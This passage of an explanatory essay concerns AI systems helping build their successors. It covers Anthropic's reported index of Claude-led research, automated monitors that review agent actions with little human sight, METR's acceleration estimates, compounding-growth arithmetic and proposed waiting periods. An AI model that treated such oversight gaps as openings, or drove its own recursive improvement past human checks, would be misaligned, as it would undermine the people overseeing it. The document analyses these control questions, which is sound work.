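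When restoration is the only support that people give AI, natural selection in the model favours no help at all if people's ability to recognise which systems helped them falls below a critical value. The same happens if AI's ability to restore itself, compared with people's capacity to restore it, rises above another. Dependence also protects people because, when AI can't restore itself, a shrinking human population weakens AI too. Under the model's assumptions, this keeps AI from driving the human population to zero. Once AI can grow without people, the loop can reinforce either human growth or human decline.

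*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) finds in simulations that both too little and too much governance can lead to worse outcomes, including domination by one side and lock-in. This model and Lo and Zhao's show what follows from their assumptions, but they don't measure how close any real society is to a threshold.

A small increase in a feedback loop's strength can have a large effect if it pushes the loop past a threshold, so it is little reassurance about any particular loop that AI differs only in degree. Thresholds don't make AI unique, because loops without AI can cross them too, as when depositors start a bank run by word of mouth.

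### Designers who use AI to build AI

Hiring can't reproduce a system that runs without people, so the people who revise AI systems are especially important to the argument. They are beginning to hand parts of that work to AI. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February.

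The index uses a scale from 0, for no AI involvement, to 5, for AI working with no person in the loop. At level 3, "collaborates", Claude does large pieces of work under close direction. At level 4, "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above. Anthropic said no measured area had reached level 5.

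Anthropic produced these figures about itself, using its own models. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated Claude's level of contribution. If that model tends to overrate Claude's contribution, the 26 percent figure is too high. A steady bias would matter less for the large rise since February.

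Software does most of the supervising too. Raj reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any time in August. One monitoring system checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. Another flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and people saw about 50 of those, or one in 2,000.

This need not mean the company's managers have less control. In Ashby's account, a more capable regulator gives more control to whoever sets its target. If managers can choose what the next model should be good at and check the result, faster AI researchers let them achieve more. Checking is the difficult part, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code had become the bottleneck at Anthropic by mid-2026.

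The independent research organisation METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI. People remained in charge and mainly used AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

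Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's wider estimate that progress might be 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before. The benchmarks measure tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the real improvement. METR's estimate that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration is also very uncertain. The assessment is harder for outsiders to check because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details would help other developers go faster.

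In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't make a whole company equally fast. A rule called Amdahl's law shows why. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *k* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

If AI takes over steps that account for 55 percent of the time in a feedback loop and does them 12 times as fast, the whole loop runs only about twice as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would make it only about 2.2 times as fast, because people would still take as long over the other 45 percent. The human part limits the loop's speed, which gives a company in a hurry a reason to automate that part as well.

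### Whether the acceleration compounds

Faster research produces better models, which could make research faster still. Suppose the first model takes 100 days and each new model takes 20 percent more research than the last. If the models don't help with research, the next two take 120 and 144 days. If each model instead makes research 1.5 times as fast as it was with the previous model, the next two take 80 and 64 days, since 1.2/1.5 = 0.8. If that pattern continued, an endless series of models would in theory fit into 500 days. The intervals shrink whenever the speed-up per model is greater than 1.2.

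METR's estimate doesn't show which side of such a line Anthropic is on, because a single lasting improvement in tools could also double the pace. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities) within a year. Shortages of computing power, data or ideas could prevent this. According to Infobae, METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind several times and had little confidence in that conclusion.

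Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is crossed when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it, while Anthropic said it "may imminently" do so. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of mid-July posed low catastrophic risks, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. People can disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed even with unusual access to the data, so a threshold in a written policy doesn't work as automatically as a thermostat's setting.

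In an essay on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company will delay the loop by waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. He recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days in the same essay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei said that AI could not yet build its successors without people, but might be able to soon.

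A delay slows growth in this loop without reducing how much each model improves the next, whereas in a thermostat, acting on old readings can make the swings grow. If every model helps to build its successor, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 new models a year. A 60-day wait would allow six, and a 90-day wait four. In the 500-day example, a wait would stop the intervals from shrinking toward zero, so the endless series would no longer fit into any fixed period.

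In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. If AI were six generations from a dangerous level of ability, such waits would add at most 84 days in total, and fewer if older models kept the research moving in the meantime. A 90-day rule would add at most 540 days. Either rule would help only if people used the time to examine the new model and were prepared to keep it out of the feedback loop.
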